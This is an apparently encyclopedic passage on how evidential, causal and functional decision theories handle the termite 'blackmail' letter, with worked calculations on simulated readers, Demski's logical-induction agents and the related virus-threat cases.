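EDT's best defence against the letter seems to be that the predictors an owner might really meet would go by her habits, character and stated intentions, which she knows at least as well as they do. An EDT agent would still pay a perfect predictor.

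A condition in Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that last claim. Neal defends CDT and writes about Newcomb's problem, but the condition also applies to the letter. For a case to count as a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser knows, including her first inclination and the arguments she has remembered so far, may change her confidence that the prediction is right, given either act. The predictor who misses slips violates this condition, because an owner who knows that she is inclined to refuse can be certain that its forecast is right if she refuses and wrong if she pays. If the condition holds, an accuracy of 99% gives the same probabilities that made Eve pay.

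Neal argues that ordinary statistical methods could meet the condition closely enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, without a supernatural predictor. Part of his case is that people can reconsider, and may reach a conclusion quite unlike their first inclination. If he is right, self-knowledge protects an owner who reasons evidentially from predictors who know only what she can notice in herself, but not from one who has found a pattern in people's choices that she can't notice. She can't tell which kind she is facing from the wording of the letter or the predictor's record of success.

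Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence and ratification also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is only 99% accurate. An evidentialist who uses them to justify refusing the letter's demand therefore gives up the million dollars that she usually cites in favour of her theory.

### Changing the theory, or accepting the payment

*Egan and Agents* proposes to change EDT's formula. It objects that comparing two acts requires the agent to rely on the evidence that each would provide, although she will perform only one. "If I pay, the house will turn out to be sound" leads her to a falsehood if the house has termites, and "if I refuse, it will turn out to have termites" does so if the house is sound. She knows in advance that one of these conditionals will mislead her.

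The proposed remedy applies to any fact that matters to the agent and is correlated with her act but causally independent of it. For such a fact, she replaces her real conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act. If *q* is the fictive probability of termites, the expected loss is *q*L + c from paying and *q*L from refusing, so she refuses whatever the value of *q*.

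This owner does choose a single act after reading the letter, but the remedy removes the only term in which EDT differs from CDT. The paper concedes that the argument borrows from CDT. It stops short of adopting CDT because of a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Under CDT, he should press, since he now thinks it unlikely that he is one. The case may be a reason to want a theory between EDT and CDT, but it gives someone who follows EDT as it stands no reason to refuse to pay.

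The philosopher Huw Price, whose defence of EDT the same paper discusses, questions whether a deliberating agent can have such lopsided conditional probabilities. In his example, Coco, a chocolate lover, learns that the state that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Coco may well doubt that statistics about other people apply to a choice she has not yet made. The owner has less reason for that doubt, because her probabilities follow from the rule for sending the letter and not from other people's behaviour.

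Some evidentialists defend paying instead. In an online discussion, *paper fdt in an evolutionary environment*, one participant argues that a chosen act is evidence whether or not it causes anything, and asks why anyone would also require physical causation. On this view, an agent should pick the option with the best predicted outcome. A reply brings up XOR blackmail. The participant's position is consistent and avoids the difficulties about tickles and certainty, but it gives the agent no grounds for refusing.

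### The reader who may be a simulation

A predictor that foresees even what an owner can't notice in herself needs some way to make its forecasts. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only by accurately simulating the chooser's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. On a functionalist view, a mind is defined by what a system does, not what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious. Its experience would be indistinguishable from a real person's, so someone deciding which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem could not tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulated one.

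Treutlein had applied this idea to the letter in 2017. The reader can't tell whether she is real or simulated before she chooses, because a simulation that knew what it was would no longer serve its purpose. Philosophers call this anthropic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which observer one is. Treutlein writes that it makes decision theories "more updateless", since an agent who follows them now chooses without knowing exactly where she is in the scenario.

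Whether this leads EDT to refuse depends on how the reader should assign probabilities when she may be either of two people. The following calculation is new and does not come from the literature. It keeps the running example and assumes that:

- the predictor runs exactly one conscious simulation, whether or not the house has termites;
- the simulation reads the same letter, can't tell that she is simulated, and always chooses as the real owner would;
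- the simulation cares about the real owner's losses and has none of her own.

If the owner is someone who pays, only the simulation reads the letter in a world with termites, because the predictor then sends nothing to the real owner. In a world without termites, both the simulation and the real owner read it. If she is someone who refuses, both read it in a world with termites, and only the simulation reads it in a world without them.

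Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class, in whichever world is actual. If that class consists of the letter's readers, it has at least one member in every possible world, so finding herself in it doesn't change the probability of any world. The chance of termites stays at 10% whatever she does.

The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to worlds that contain more observers in her situation. If she pays, the weights are 0.1 × 1 for termites and 0.9 × 2 for no termites, so the chance of termites is 0.1/1.9, or about 5.3%. If she refuses, the weights are 0.1 × 2 and 0.9 × 1, so the chance is 0.2/1.1, or about 18.2%.

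| What the reader assumes | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she is certainly the real owner | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| self-sampling among letter-readers | 10% | 10% | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| self-indication | 5.3% | 18.2% | $53,579 | $181,818 |

Under self-sampling, EDT refuses by a margin of $900. This equals the expected cost, before any letter arrives, of being disposed to pay rather than refuse (a 90% chance of losing $1,000), which confirms Treutlein's remark. Under self-indication, EDT still pays, but the most it would pay falls from just under $1,000,000 to about $136,000.

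This refusal depends on the reference class containing only people who read the letter. If the class also includes the real owner when no letter reaches her, a payer's world has two members with or without termites. One of them reads the letter if there are termites, and both read it if there are none. Self-sampling then gives a 5.3% chance of termites if she pays and 18.2% if she refuses, the same as self-indication, so EDT pays. Adding the neighbours to the class does not change these figures.

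Concern for the real owner also matters. If the simulation cared only about herself and had nothing at stake, the reader would weight any loss by the probability that she was the real owner. Under self-sampling among letter-readers, her expected loss would be $450 if she paid and $50,000 if she refused, so she would pay.

More simulations would help her refuse. If many copies read the letter in every world, one additional real reader barely changes the count, and under self-indication both chances move towards 10%. EDT pays with up to 199 simulations and refuses with 200 or more. However, a predictor with a reliable simulation doesn't need to run it 200 times.

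Isaacs and Levinstein found a similar dependence in their Torture case, where the prisoner's reason to pay disappeared under the Relevance Limiting Thesis. The narrow form of self-sampling treats the letter the same way that thesis treats the red light. Someone was bound to read the letter, so the reader learns nothing about her house from it.

Many philosophers object to a consequence of the thesis. If the prisoner sees green, green, red in place of each green flash, and green, red, red in place of each red flash, then seeing red should still be some evidence that the coin landed tails. But he was certain to see both colours at some point, so the thesis implies that seeing either one gives him no evidence about the coin. An evidential owner who refuses on these grounds has to accept the same sort of result about her letter.

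Simulation is also only one way to make a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and Casper notes that simulating an agent from its source code is sufficient but not necessary for the dependence these problems require. If the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's original case can work out from the source code what the trading system will do, without creating a second conscious reader, the system has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation. If he also makes no mistakes, knowing its own inclinations will not give the system grounds to refuse either.

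## Why causal reasoning refuses, and a causal learner that pays

An owner who follows CDT can refuse without knowing how the predictor makes its forecasts or how well she knows her own inclinations. Let *q* be her probability, after reading the letter, that she has termites. Paying can't change the condition of the house, so she uses the same *q* for both acts:

value of paying = *q* × (−L − c) + (1 − *q*) × (−c) = −*q*L − c

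value of refusing = *q* × (−L) + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −*q*L

Refusing is better by c ($1,000 in the running example) whatever *q* is. If she initially thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, *q* is 10%, and she expects to lose $101,000 by paying and $100,000 by refusing. If she is certain that she will refuse, *q* is 100%, and she expects to lose $1,001,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

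This argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so CDT recommends refusing whether the predictor is perfect or just tosses a coin. It doesn't depend on the stakes either, so a stock-trading system that followed CDT would keep its $100 million. CDT does recommend giving in to extortion when the payment would prevent a larger loss.

Her decision to refuse is also stable. As she comes to expect that she will refuse, *q* rises towards 100%, but *q* cancels out of the comparison. CDT's advice is unstable in Death in Damascus, the case that gave Soares and Levinstein's paper its title. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and fleeing would cost her $1,000. Under CDT, she should flee if she expects to stay, and stay if she expects to flee.

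The argument for refusing looks like a simple appeal to dominance, because refusing leaves the agent $1,000 better off whether or not she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that dominance is not a neutral test, because decision theories differ on how to imagine the acts an agent does not perform. Someone who imagines paying by conditioning on it finds that paying "dominates". The causal argument therefore needs a reason for holding fixed whether she has termites.

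### What an intervention changes

The reason comes from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for the letter has the same arrows as Melas Kyriazi's, but the owner's disposition replaces her policy. The letter and her disposition each have an arrow to the payment, and the termites are an earlier, indirect cause of it.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent evaluates an act by finding the node for it, cutting the arrows into that node and setting it to the act she is considering. She then follows the arrows out of the node to see what changes. The only arrow out of the payment node leads to her loss. Setting the payment to $1,000 therefore makes her $1,000 poorer and doesn't change the termites, her disposition, the forecast or the letter.

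Eve conditions on the payment and cuts no arrows in the causal graph, so she can also reason back from her payment to her disposition, and from there to the state of the house. CDT leaves this reasoning out because neither her disposition nor the state of the house is an effect of paying.

Cutting the arrows gives an odd result when the predictor is perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares ask Carl, their imaginary follower of CDT, what would have happened if he had paid. Carl has termites, and he answers that he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost the money too. But then the predictor would have made a mistake, which a perfect predictor never does. They take this as a sign of what goes wrong for CDT in Newcomb's problem, where Carl imagines leaving $1,000 behind without imagining that the predictor would have foreseen it.

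Carl can reply that he isn't forecasting an error. He is isolating the effect of the payment, and to do that he may describe a situation that he knows will never arise. We can't use this case to decide whether his reply is good enough, because an FDT agent also refuses. She imagines that no letter would have come if she were someone who paid, but like Carl, she assumes that paying wouldn't change whether she has termites.

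Carl's refusal depends on having the right causal graph. In the story, the homeowner is told that the predictor had nothing to do with the infestation, but a real agent would have to work out the graph for itself. Soares and Fallenstein complain that CDT gives no instructions for doing this, and that even treating "the agent's act" as a single node is a simplification, since the act arises from very many transistors or neurons. People usually find out what causes what by experimenting, and researchers have described an agent that learns about its own acts this way and pays when the letter arrives.

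### Probabilities for mathematical claims

If an agent is a program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of what implies it, so she would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

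Logical induction is their method for assigning probabilities to such claims and improving them while a slower process produces proofs. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices pass their test if no trading strategy that a computer can generate efficiently could make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. Prices that pass come to reflect any pattern in the claims, because a pattern they persistently missed would be a source of profit. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), uses the same reasoning to show that each price settles down, since a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high forever.

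Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that passes the test a logical inductor. It learns to give a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π that it has no quick way to compute. It can also assign probabilities to the outputs of long computations and to claims about its own probabilities, so an agent that uses one can learn to predict itself. They acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the long run, that the algorithm is impractical, and that it does not make decisions.

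### LIEDT and LICDT

Abram Demski, a researcher in decision theory, examined two agents that add a decision rule to a logical inductor. LIEDT is meant to follow evidential decision theory, and LICDT causal decision theory. He does not claim to have invented either, and says people around MIRI had discussed both since shortly after logical induction was developed. Each agent faces the same kind of problem repeatedly, with more steps of logical induction before each new choice. When it chooses, it takes as given everything it has observed, including the arrival of a letter.

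In a small proportion ε of rounds, the agent explores by trying an act regardless of how good it looks. It needs a way to do this that it can't foresee. Demski uses a sentence that refers to its own probability and is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below ε. If the inductor's price for the sentence were reliably below ε, the sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying it. If the price were reliably above ε, the sentence would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. The price therefore stays close to ε. The agent explores when the sentence is true, and it then takes whichever act it least expected to take while exploring. With two acts available, it takes each in at least ε/2 of all rounds in the long run.

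This removes Spohn's difficulty about conditioning on an act of probability zero, because no act ever has probability zero. The two agents differ only in how they evaluate acts when they aren't exploring:

LIEDT's value for act *a* = expected utility, given that the agent does *a*

LICDT's value for act *a* = expected utility, given that the agent is exploring and does *a*

LICDT's rule works like a randomised trial. If a coin decided who smoked in the smoking lesion example, smokers and non-smokers would have the lesion equally often. An agent that looked only at the cases decided by the coin would see that smoking does no harm.

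The rule can also get an agent out of the trap in the Cosmic Ray Problem. Suppose that exploring replaces the cosmic ray, so any agent that explores must pay $1,000 for a check-up. An LIEDT agent that normally takes the $1 stays in the trap, because it takes the $100 only when it explores. LICDT compares the $100 with the $1 using only exploratory choices. Both options then include the cost of the check-up, so the $100 is better by $99.

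### Why LICDT pays

In Demski's version of the letter, an AI researcher can predict both the agent and a disaster. The disaster has a probability of 0.01, and the agent cannot reliably tell in which rounds it will happen. The researcher demands half of what the disaster would cost, so if the demand is 1, a disaster costs the agent 2. The agent loses any payment it makes whether or not there is a disaster. The researcher decides whether to write by the same rule as the homeowner's predictor, and he foresees the agent's exploratory acts as well as its deliberate ones.

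Demski's theorem is that LICDT comes to pay whenever it receives the letter and is not exploring. The proof is short:

1. LICDT judges paying by the rounds in which it received the letter and paid as an experiment. The letter is always true, so there was no disaster in any of them, and the agent lost 1.
2. It judges refusing by the rounds in which it received the letter and refused as an experiment. There was a disaster in every one of them, and the agent lost 2.
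3. A logical inductor learns both regularities, so its expected losses approach 1 for paying and 2 for refusing.
4. LICDT therefore pays.

Demski's theorem doesn't fit the usual grouping, described in the entry *termite dilemma*, in which CDT and FDT refuse to pay and EDT pays. In the theorem, an agent meant to reason causally pays, as an evidential agent would.

The experiments themselves are not the problem. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds, half the time by paying and half the time by refusing. Demski does not count the outcomes over a million rounds, but they can be calculated from his set-up. The table includes the rounds in which no letter comes, and classifies them by what the agent would have done if one had come.

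| If the letter came, the agent would | Rounds | Disasters | Letters | Average loss in rounds with a letter | Average loss in all these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay as an experiment | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 1.01 |
| refuse as an experiment | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |

Disasters are equally common in both rows, as they should be in a properly randomised trial. Over all the rounds, the agent loses about fifty times as much when it is set to pay. But LICDT takes the letter as given, so it considers only the rounds with a letter. The researcher selected those rounds by comparing the experimental act with the disaster.

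Medical researchers guard against a similar failure. If the doctor who enrols patients in a trial knows which treatment the next patient will get, he can save the new drug for healthier patients, which makes it look effective even if the assignments were randomized. Trials therefore conceal each patient's assignment until that patient has enrolled. LICDT randomizes its acts but can't conceal them from the researcher, who decides which rounds it learns from.

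### When the predictor can't foresee the experiments

Demski claims more generally that LIEDT and LICDT both pay a perfect predictor and both refuse a fallible one, though he says he did not prove this. The fallible predictor in his version of Newcomb's problem uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so it can foresee the agent's choice only as well as the agent can.

A researcher with that limitation would know whether the agent was inclined to pay but not whether it was about to explore. Exploring then can't change which letters the agent gets, so it shows only that paying costs money, and LICDT learns to refuse. An evidential homeowner refuses for the same reason when the predictor can read her inclinations but can't foresee her slips.

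LICDT would still pay some other fallible predictors. If the researcher is right 99% of the time about every kind of act, including exploratory ones, LICDT's estimates match the evidential calculation for a predictor of that accuracy, so it pays with the termite figures. With Demski's own figures, refusing is only very slightly better at 99% accuracy. The agent's choice depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploratory acts, and the predictor's occasional mistakes do not by themselves keep it from paying.

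In Newcomb's problem, the same limitation leads LIEDT to take both boxes. Demski sets the expected prize in the closed box at 10 times the probability that the inductor assigns to taking one box, and the other box is worth 1. LIEDT knows that probability before it acts, so its act gives it no further evidence about the prize, and taking both boxes is better by 1. If the predictor knows the act itself, taking one box brings 10 and taking both brings 1, so the evidential and causal agents both take one. Both agents therefore make the usual causal choice unless the predictor knows more than they do, in which case they make the usual evidential one.

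### The law of logical causality

Demski had already proposed a principle that fits these results, which he calls the law of logical causality. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act.

The law is based on a strong form of the tickle defence. An agent that knows its own inclinations would learn nothing about its act from news of the smoking lesion, so the lesion can still count as a cause. But the agent would learn something about its act from a perfect forecast that it could not learn by examining itself. The same is true of news of the disaster once the letter has arrived. Under the law, LICDT must therefore count the disaster as an effect of refusing.

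Demski proposed the law while looking for conditions under which CDT and EDT would always agree, and he calls it "a bit rough". He does not think that paying can prevent a disaster that has already happened. The law accurately describes what LICDT learns, because the agent's experiments can't separate the disaster from the act. But it is wrong as a rule for drawing the homeowner's graph, because the termites came before the forecast.

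According to Demski, the law follows from an agent's trust in its own experiments. If the agent assumes that its exploratory acts are independent of everything that came before them, it can't learn from those acts that a better-informed predictor came first. It finds a correlation between the act and the forecast, and since it has assumed that nothing earlier could explain the correlation, it has to treat the forecast as an effect of the act.

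The law and the agents' self-knowledge are two of Demski's conditions for CDT and EDT to agree. Another is that the environment must not respond differently to exploratory and deliberate acts. LIEDT and LICDT by definition give the same value to an act that the agent takes only when exploring, and this condition makes their values match for the usual act too. The letter meets the condition because the researcher cares only about what the agent does, so it makes no difference that LICDT ignores deliberate acts. Demski also conjectures, without proof, that the two agents could settle on the same behaviour in a narrower class of problems.

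LICDT fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. In one version, a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment but leaves it alone if the agent crosses deliberately. Every experimental crossing ends in disaster, so LICDT learns never to cross, although a deliberate crossing would be safe. LICDT also responds wrongly to the letter, even though the researcher treats experiments and decisions exactly alike.

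### Refusing for a bad reason

Exploration is one way to work out what would follow from an act that the agent won't perform, a problem that any theory of choice faces. Some decision theories use agents that search for proofs about the consequences of their acts. If such an agent could prove that it would refuse, it could also prove anything about what would follow from paying, because a false assumption implies every statement. The "chicken rule" prevents this by requiring an agent that can prove what it will do to do something else. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent then can't prove what it will do. Demski compares this to learning from an experiment that nobody performs.

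Logical inductors can follow a probabilistic version. An agent that becomes more than 1 − ε sure of an act must do something else. Demski later realised that, under this rule, LIEDT and LICDT can avoid losing much money to the letter after all, provided that disasters are much rarer than exploration. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, over all rounds, the agent receives the letter and pays at least as often as ε.
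2. Disasters are so rare that nearly every letter then comes because the agent is going to pay. The inductor learns this, and on seeing a letter becomes more than 1 − ε sure that the agent will pay.
3. The rule now obliges the agent to refuse. If it refuses, only the rare disasters produce letters, which contradicts the supposition.

So the agent receives the letter and pays with frequency below ε. In most rounds, the researcher finds that the agent would refuse, and so sends no letter. The agent refuses because it is too confident that it will pay, a reason Demski calls "bonkers". It never learns that paying wastes money.

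How well this protects the agent depends on ε and the chance of a disaster. Suppose ε is 1%, so the agent can be at most 99% sure that it will pay. If its confidence settles at 99% and is accurate, it pays in response to 99 of every 100 letters. That rate and the chance of a disaster together determine how often it pays over all rounds, including those without a letter.

| Chance of a disaster | Share of all rounds in which the agent would pay if the letter came |
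|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% |

With a one-in-a-million disaster, the agent would pay in only about one round in 10,000, so it loses very little. But it pays almost every time it receives a letter. In 100 million rounds, it would get about 10,000 letters and pay about 9,900 of them. The refusals that protect it occur almost entirely in the researcher's forecasts. With the homeowner's 10% chance of termites, the rule would give her little protection, and even Demski's original 1% would leave an agent paying in half of all rounds.

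The same rule does harm when the predictor rewards the expected act. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone when it is full. An agent that kept seeing the large box full would become more and more sure that it takes only that box when it is full. Once its confidence passed the ceiling, the rule would require it to take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. Demski concludes that the agent sees a full box only a finite number of times, after which the large box is always empty. He thinks other ways of exploring do only a little better against perfect predictors.

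### Whether LICDT deserves its name

Demski maintains that LIEDT and LICDT are real forms of EDT and CDT, and that they behave unexpectedly because their agents know themselves so well and learn causes by experiment. He also thinks the usual comparison of the theories is unfair, because philosophers give a CDT agent a graph of physical causes but assume that an EDT agent notices a logical link between its act and the forecast. An EDT agent with only the physical graph might see no such link, because it might know everything the predictor had observed about it.

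His complaint is sound for Newcomb's problem, but it does not make LICDT's payment a causal decision. CDT needs the probability of a disaster under an intervention on the act, whereas LICDT uses the probability of a disaster given an exploratory act. The two are equal if exploration makes the act independent of everything it can't influence, given what the agent has observed. The letter breaks that independence because it arrives only when the act and the disaster stand in a particular relation. LICDT tries to estimate causal effects, but its method is biased. Carl, with the same million rounds of data and a correct graph, would refuse.

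He might even infer the graph from the data. Disasters are equally common in rounds set for experimental payment and rounds set for experimental refusal, as long as he includes the rounds without letters. An agent that could work out afterwards what it would have done in the rounds without letters could discover that its answer doesn't affect whether a disaster happens. LICDT never makes this comparison, because once it has a demand to answer, it considers only rounds in which a letter came.

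## How the letter differs from a threat

A CDT agent refuses the letter's demand because paying has no effect on the termites. The same reasoning would recommend paying in response to a threat, because there payment does prevent a loss.

### What makes a demand a threat

A threat is a conditional commitment to harm someone unless they pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is feasible, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The analysis measures the harm against a default, which might be what the threatener would do if she were simply pursuing her own interests. By default, Alice wouldn't press the button, since pressing it only costs her money.

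The termite letter contains a demand and mentions a loss, but it does not commit the predictor to doing anything. The homeowner would have termites just as often without the predictor, so if she refuses to pay, she is no worse off for having dealt with the predictor. Bob, by contrast, would keep his $10,000 if Alice were not involved, but he loses all of it if he refuses and she presses the button.

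Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people normally mean something else by it. His objection fits this definition, although his 2017 paper with Soares uses the name. "Extortion" is no better by the same definition. The name matters because it suggests that an agent who refuses to pay when it gets the letter can also resist threats. Two other cases in Soares and Fallenstein's report do contain threats, and they show that this doesn't follow.

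### A virus for agents who will pay

Counterfactual Blackmail has the same stock-trading system and perfectly accurate researcher as the original version of the letter, but the researcher has now written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million within that day. He is very risk-averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

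Suppose the system follows CDT and finds that the virus is out. It can't undo the release, so it treats the release as fixed, just as the homeowner treats the termites as fixed. But here, paying stops the virus. Paying costs the system $100 million and refusing costs it at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus.

A system that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher leaves it alone. CDT gives the right advice before the release. Soares and Fallenstein note that, under CDT, a designer should build a system that refuses, and a system whose code is about to be stolen should pay for a way to bind itself to refuse. CDT recommends paying the researcher only after the release.

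EDT recommends paying too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller case with the same structure, Mechanical Blackmail, in which a computer program will publish material that incriminates both the blackmailer and her victim. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, but the victim can prevent it by paying $1,000 within 24 hours. Eve, who follows EDT, and Carl, who follows CDT, both pay. If the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever gets the demand, so Eve can't strictly evaluate refusing. If there is any chance of error, she can, and she still prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000.

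An agent who chooses by policy compares what payers and refusers lose before any demand arrives, and refuses both the letter and the virus. With the letter, refusing is the better policy however good or bad the predictor is. With a threat, the threatener's accuracy matters, because a wrong forecast can bring the full harm down on a refuser. If L is the harm and c the demand, refusing is the better policy only when:

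P(threat | would refuse) × L < P(threat | would pay) × c

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. A refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an agent who follows FDT refuses. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) For the stock-trading system, refusing is still better at much higher error rates, because the researcher demands two-thirds of the damage. Even if he mistakenly attacked 60% of the systems that would refuse, refusers would lose $90 million on average and payers would lose $100 million.

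### A forecast from old source code

Retro Blackmail uses the same virus and the same sums, but the researcher has a copy of the system's original source code. After he gets the copy, and before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself. He knows this and has to predict what the system will do.

A system does best if it would take the chance to commit itself to refusing, because the researcher could tell this from the original code and would not release the virus.

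A system that follows CDT passes up the chance. Let *r* be the probability it assigns to a release. The researcher bases his forecast on a copy that he already holds, and nothing the system does to itself now can causally affect what he concludes from it. The system therefore uses the same *r* for both options:

expected loss if it stays as it is = *r* × $100 million

expected loss if it binds itself to refuse = *r* × $150 million

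To the system, binding itself to refuse looks worse by *r* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a system certain of being attacked would even pay $49 million to avoid this change. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the system's original code, expects it to pay, and releases the virus.

Letting the system modify itself earlier doesn't help. Even before the researcher has the code, the system reasons that he will base his forecast on the original version, whose behaviour it cannot affect by changing itself now. CDT would recommend a refusing system only to someone who could act before the code existed, such as its designer. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying agents that start with CDT would not repair this weakness. Such agents would protect themselves against predictions whose causal history begins after the change, but anyone with their original code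 could still exploit them.

Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent choosing by policy still pays in Retro Blackmail if it considers only the policy's physical effects, although it refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail. To refuse in both, it must also take account of the logical correlation between its own choice and the copy's behaviour.

"Toward Idealized Decision Theory" gives no verdict for EDT in Retro Blackmail, but the verdict follows from EDT's formula. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly 99% of the time and the system does not yet know what it will do. If it binds itself to refuse, that is evidence that he foresaw the refusal, so it expects a 1% chance of the virus and a loss of $1.5 million. If it leaves itself unchanged, it expects a 99% chance of the virus and a loss of $99 million, so it binds itself. Eve pays when she gets the letter because she treats her act as evidence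 about something she can't affect, and the same reasoning leads the system to protect itself here. But if it couldn't rewrite itself before the release, it would pay.

| Case | What paying achieves | CDT | EDT | Policy choice, physical effects only | Policy choice with logical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | nothing | refuses | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | stops the virus | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
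| Retro Blackmail | stops the virus | pays | binds itself to refuse if it can, otherwise pays | pays | refuses |

An agent's response to the letter does not show how it would respond to a threat, which has to be tested separately. CDT refuses to pay when it receives the letter but pays in both virus cases, applying the same rule each time. EDT pays when it receives the letter but can refuse to pay in Retro Blackmail, where CDT pays.

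### The one-dollar demand

Refusing a threat carries a risk that refusing the letter does not, because the threatener may make a mistake and carry out the harm. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz bases an objection to FDT on this risk. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you are already facing it.

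He adds that you are certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers, and that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. The blackmailer's fallibility blocks an easy reply, which a reader made in the comments on his essay. If the blackmailer never erred, a committed refuser could never receive the demand, and the case in which refusing brings ruin would be impossible.

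Defenders of FDT can still say that the blackmailer would probably not have threatened a known refuser. How much this helps depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers anyway, which Schwarz leaves open. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls his blackmail case "a bit vaguely defined". If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only if the blackmailer also threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Another commenter argued similarly in 2022 that FDT recommends paying small demands if the blackmailer sometimes makes threats without regard to how people will respond. Schwarz accepted that this could happen, but answered that some blackmailers would still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

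If the blackmailer threatened one refuser in ten million, refusers would lose 10 cents on average and payers would lose $1. Refusing would be the better policy by 90 cents, but it would ruin the one person the blackmailer had misjudged. She would know that she was the exception and that a dollar would save her. The better average would not help her, which is a real drawback of FDT.

A commenter passed on another defence, that the person reading the demand may be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's forecast, and that her choice helps determine whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Treutlein's argument about simulated readers of the letter makes this defence clearer, but only if the forecast involves a conscious copy of the reader, which a blackmailer who judges people by their reputation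 doesn't create.

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment theory* suggests calling FDT "commitment theory" rather than treating it as a rival to CDT and EDT. Someone could then agree that it is best to commit to refusing before any threat arrives, without agreeing that FDT is the right theory of how to act afterwards. But this does not settle whether someone who has received a demand should keep her commitment.

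Schwarz also thinks that agents with the right desires can deter blackmail without giving up CDT. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion, and exposing it would hurt them both. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, CDT tells him to refuse, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. His pride has to outweigh the difference between the harm and the demand. That difference is $50 million in the virus case, and $999,999 when paying $1 would avert a million-dollar loss. If Stormy misjudged him and blackmailed him anyway, a man that proud would accept ruin. He would behave as FDT recommends, but Schwarz could call him rational because he would get what he most wanted.

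None of this counts against refusing the letter, since that refusal never causes a loss. CDT, which Schwarz defends, recommends paying his blackmailer but refusing to pay the predictor.

### Threats that refusing doesn't prevent

The reply to Schwarz assumes that the threatener would have held back if he had expected a refusal. But a criminal who sends the same demand to everyone on a list threatens payers and refusers equally often. The condition for refusing then reduces to L < c, so the better policy is to pay any demand smaller than the harm, including Schwarz's $1, provided that paying prevents the harm and doesn't invite more threats. The same holds if the threatener tries to predict who would refuse but can't.

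Refusing also doesn't prevent the threat if the threatener has already committed to making it. In the virus cases, the researcher can't call off the attack once he has released the virus, but he decides whether to release it by forecasting the system's response. If he had instead committed to attacking every system, a system that refused would lose $150 million and one that paid would lose $100 million.

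*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threatener and a target who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might never make the threat. But the analysis finds it just as plausible that the threatener would first commit verifiably to carrying out the threat, and that the target would foresee this and give in. It concludes that there is no obvious solution and that better prediction could help either side. The worse predictor might even have an advantage, because the other side can see its commitments and has to respond to them.

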